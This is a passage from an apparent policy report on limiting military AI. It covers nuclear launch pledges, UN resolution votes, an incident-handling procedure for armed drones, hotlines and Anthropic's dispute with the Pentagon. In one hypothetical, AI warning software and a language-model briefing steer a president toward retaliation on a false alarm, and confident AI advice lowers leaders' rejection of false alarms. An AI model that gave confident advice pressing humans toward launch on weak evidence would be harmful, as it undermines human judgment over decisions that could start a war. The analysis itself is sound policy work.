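Accounts of the scope of the two leaders' statement differ. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. SIPRI (2025) describes one on human control over nuclear command, control and communications, which would also cover the networks that carry warnings and orders. Messmer's narrower reading is closer to what the leaders announced. On that reading, the statement rules out a machine that fires nuclear weapons by itself but allows one that recommends a launch to a president.

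The pledge was easy to make, since neither government was known to want automatic launch. Horowitz values it mainly as a sign that two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Messmer proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states or, if they can't agree on a joint text, asking each leader to make the same declaration separately.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the officers who check a warning before the president hears of it. The United States, Britain and France presented similar principles to a nuclear treaty conference that year.

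The policy's current status is less clear. A posture review is an executive document that a new administration can replace without asking Congress. In December 2024 Congress stated in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. This gives the "executing" half of the 2022 promise some support in law, but gives the "informing" half less. Since then, the Trump administration has voted against a United Nations text calling for human control over the whole system.

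### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in October 2025, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Its first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" of governments' nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. The resolution does not bind governments, and the paragraph provides no way to verify that they comply.

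The Assembly also voted on a broader resolution about military AI that mostly arranges further discussion in Geneva. Draft resolutions go first to a committee where all member states can vote.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Committee, November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
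| Full Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Eight states voted against the nuclear resolution in committee: Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. All but Argentina and Burundi have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained in the Assembly.

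Oddly, Britain, France and the United States rejected a principle very close to their own, but their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution covers far more than launch, and a government that wants software to filter radar tracks in seconds may not want to argue about whether a person "controls" each step. The United States also dislikes the forum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US complaint that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime", and links the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook.

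This attitude is fairly new. According to the United Nations, only North Korea and Russia opposed the general text on military AI in 2024, and the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against its successor a year later.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in both early-warning and command systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The countries making the demand have no nuclear weapons, so their agreement can't reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

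Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have produced wider agreement but weak terms. In September 2026, 128 countries accepted a non-binding framework in Geneva, according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In November, governments agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, had weakened the text, which left open whether any later rules would be legally binding.

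### What a launch pledge leaves out

A president could keep the Biden–Xi promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons while relying on software for both the warning and the advice, because a human would still decide. For example, a president might lose much of a fleet in an afternoon to missiles assigned by software. A warning program might then report a nuclear attack, a language model might draft a briefing that recommends retaliation, and the president might give the order with four minutes left.

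Requiring a human decision still greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. The example warning system in the discussion of machine warning gave about ten false alarms in 27 years. A machine with authority to fire would start a war at the first one. If leaders correctly rejected each false alarm 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a mistaken launch over the 27 years would be about 10 per cent. But if confident AI advice reduced their success rate to 95 per cent, that chance would rise to 40 per cent, even if every government kept its pledge of human control.

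The American promise about "informing" decisions comes closer to addressing the problem, though a person can approve a summary without checking the evidence behind it. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned in November 2026 that fast AI processing could leave less room for deliberation in a crisis and let false information influence military responses. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that he also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately. A useful pledge on AI advice would have to specify what the person must do, such as look at the raw radar data or consult an analyst who has not seen the software's conclusion.

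The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to conventional forces. Its signatories commit to testing their systems, training users against automation bias, and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not. SIPRI reports that over 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

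Neither document is binding or provides for inspectors. If governments follow the Declaration, it should reduce accidents and perhaps false alarms, but it does not limit how many targets a force may strike in a day or how quickly. A government that has just used Maven to hit a thousand targets is unlikely to accept such a limit, because commanders want that speed in a conventional war, even though it frightens nuclear rivals.

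### If a drone fires on a foreign ship

Governments can agree more easily on preventing accidents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments told their captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns at each other in mock attacks. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

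The rules of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement fit uncrewed vehicles badly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then collided with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that the fighter's conduct would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to fill this gap. His outline mainly covers notifying the other side and sharing information, so the details below are illustrative. Suppose an American drone boat in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese coastguard ship for a target and fires, wounding five sailors.

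1. Before the incident, the two governments have told each other which kinds of armed drone they use in the area. They have agreed on a signal that marks a vessel as uncrewed and named duty officers who answer at any hour.
2. Within minutes of the shot, the American commander orders every boat of that type to stop firing and move away. The Chinese crew can watch them go.
3. Within half an hour, the American duty officer calls the Chinese one, accepts responsibility, explains that nobody ordered an attack and offers medical help.
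4. Over the next few days, the two sides exchange radar tracks and the time of each shot. The United States pays compensation whatever the cause, so blaming the software brings no discount.
5. At the next annual meeting, American officers explain how they have prevented a repeat, without handing over the code.

The second step, withdrawing all similar boats at once, does the most to calm Beijing. Suppose Chinese leaders first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. An apology alone would barely change that estimate, because attackers apologise too. If 80 per cent of deliberate attackers and 95 per cent of innocent owners would apologise, the estimate falls only to 27 per cent. But if 10 per cent of attackers and 80 per cent of innocent owners would withdraw the boats, a withdrawal lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

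Leaders in the Hoover Institution's crisis game faced a similar misfire with no agreed procedure for handling it. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an essay arguing that states should agree on one now because they will need it when an autonomous system is involved in an accident.

The procedure would be much weaker in a war. A commander defending Taiwan could not withdraw a whole class of drones while the invasion fleet was crossing, and jamming might stop the order from reaching the drones. Horowitz also expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

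An agreement is still only a proposal. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to find out whether one was feasible. After a later workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. The resulting study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

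### Hotlines, separate networks and protected sensors

A hotline is cheap, and countries can set one up without agreeing on what AI is. The Indian and Pakistani armies used theirs to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. A hotline can help with accidents and misread exercises, because leaders usually have hours to talk. It is less useful once a warning system reports missiles. If a nearby submarine has fired, finding an interpreter could use up most of the time Chinese leaders have to decide.

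Crisis calls also help only if someone answers them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular calls about minor incidents would make it more normal to answer during a serious one. Each side can check the telephone log to see whether the other has kept a scheduled call, so this commitment is the easiest to verify.

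Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would reduce the entanglement that makes a war over Taiwan so dangerous. Horowitz accepts that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a conventional conflict, which weakens his argument that states have already planned for conventional defeat. A government can make this change without having to trust other governments. But duplicate transmitters and cables are expensive, and a rival would find it hard to confirm that the two networks are fully separate.

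Separating the missiles themselves is a harder choice, because it reduces the risk of inadvertent escalation but makes a deliberate first strike easier. In the earlier example, 20 of China's 100 dual-use launchers carried nuclear warheads and nobody outside China knew which. If China based those 20 apart, American commanders could attack the other 80 without destroying a nuclear weapon by mistake, but an attacker who wanted to disarm China would have only 20 of these launchers to find instead of 100. China would probably accept separation only if it felt sure that enough of its other weapons would survive.

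Limits on strikes against warning systems would help keep those systems working, which would make a government less likely to act on a false alarm. They would also give it less reason to launch early for fear of losing its warning systems. A modest precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference.

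A promise not to attack early-warning systems would be partly checkable, since a destroyed radar is easy to see. Jamming and cyberattacks are harder to trace and may look like equipment faults. The promise would also be harder to keep in wartime, because some warning satellites track conventional missiles too. Even if Washington and Beijing kept it, another country might not. Ukraine, for its own reasons, attacked Russian early-warning radars in 2024.

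Automated targeting could make this limit easier to follow. Armed forces could program their planning software to reject any strike on a listed radar, or any plan that uses a submarine near the coast when a slower weapon would do. The software would then apply the rule to every recommendation, however fast it worked. The Minab school strike is a reason for caution about relying on such software, because errors in the underlying data make a protected-site list unreliable.

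### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set a limit in its contract. Anthropic, whose Claude model is part of Maven, allowed many military uses but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon soon ordered their removal within 180 days.

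The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations of the company, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would.

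Whatever the courts decide, the contractual limit covered only weapons that attack without human control. The Pentagon could still use Claude to help rank targets for people to approve, as it did in the war with Iran. The limit also applies only to one company's models, and the Pentagon can buy from another company. A Chinese planner could draw little reassurance from terms that the Pentagon was trying to remove.

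### Can anyone check?

The main objection to all these promises is that governments can break them in secret. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but Horowitz points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement after an inspection. CNAS (2021) adds that AI is not a discrete technology like missiles or submarines, so there is no obvious object to count.

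Inspecting the code might make matters worse by showing a rival how to deceive the system or improve its own. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures may be those that improve safety without improving capability, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how this would work for AI. Even a list of natural events that trigger false alarms, which would help a rival avoid mistakes, would also show it how to cause them.

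Supporters of confidence-building measures reply that these need much less checking than a ban. The UN's disarmament research institute considers a blanket ban on military AI unrealistic and therefore studies such measures (UNIDIR, 2023). Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, nobody had to inspect a captain's orders, because the other captain could see whether he kept his distance. Similarly, a navy can tell whether another country's drone shows the agreed signal and whether that country calls after an accident.

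Some of these rules are worth following even if the other side doesn't. For example, a drone that keeps its distance from foreign warships is less likely to cause a clash. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Tom Shugart of CNAS recommends that the United States and its allies adopt the rules regardless of what China does.

This reply works for conduct at sea, but much less well for control over nuclear launch, where the first visible violation might be the launch itself. A pledge to keep humans in control of launch therefore has to rest on self-interest. A government with a secure second-strike capability has little use for an automatic trigger, so it will probably keep the pledge without inspectors.

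If a government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war gives up automatic retaliation, it may rely more on launching early or on giving its commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz therefore expects the states least sure of their second strike to be the least willing to sign. North Korea, one of his examples of a vulnerable nuclear power, voted against the UN resolution in committee.
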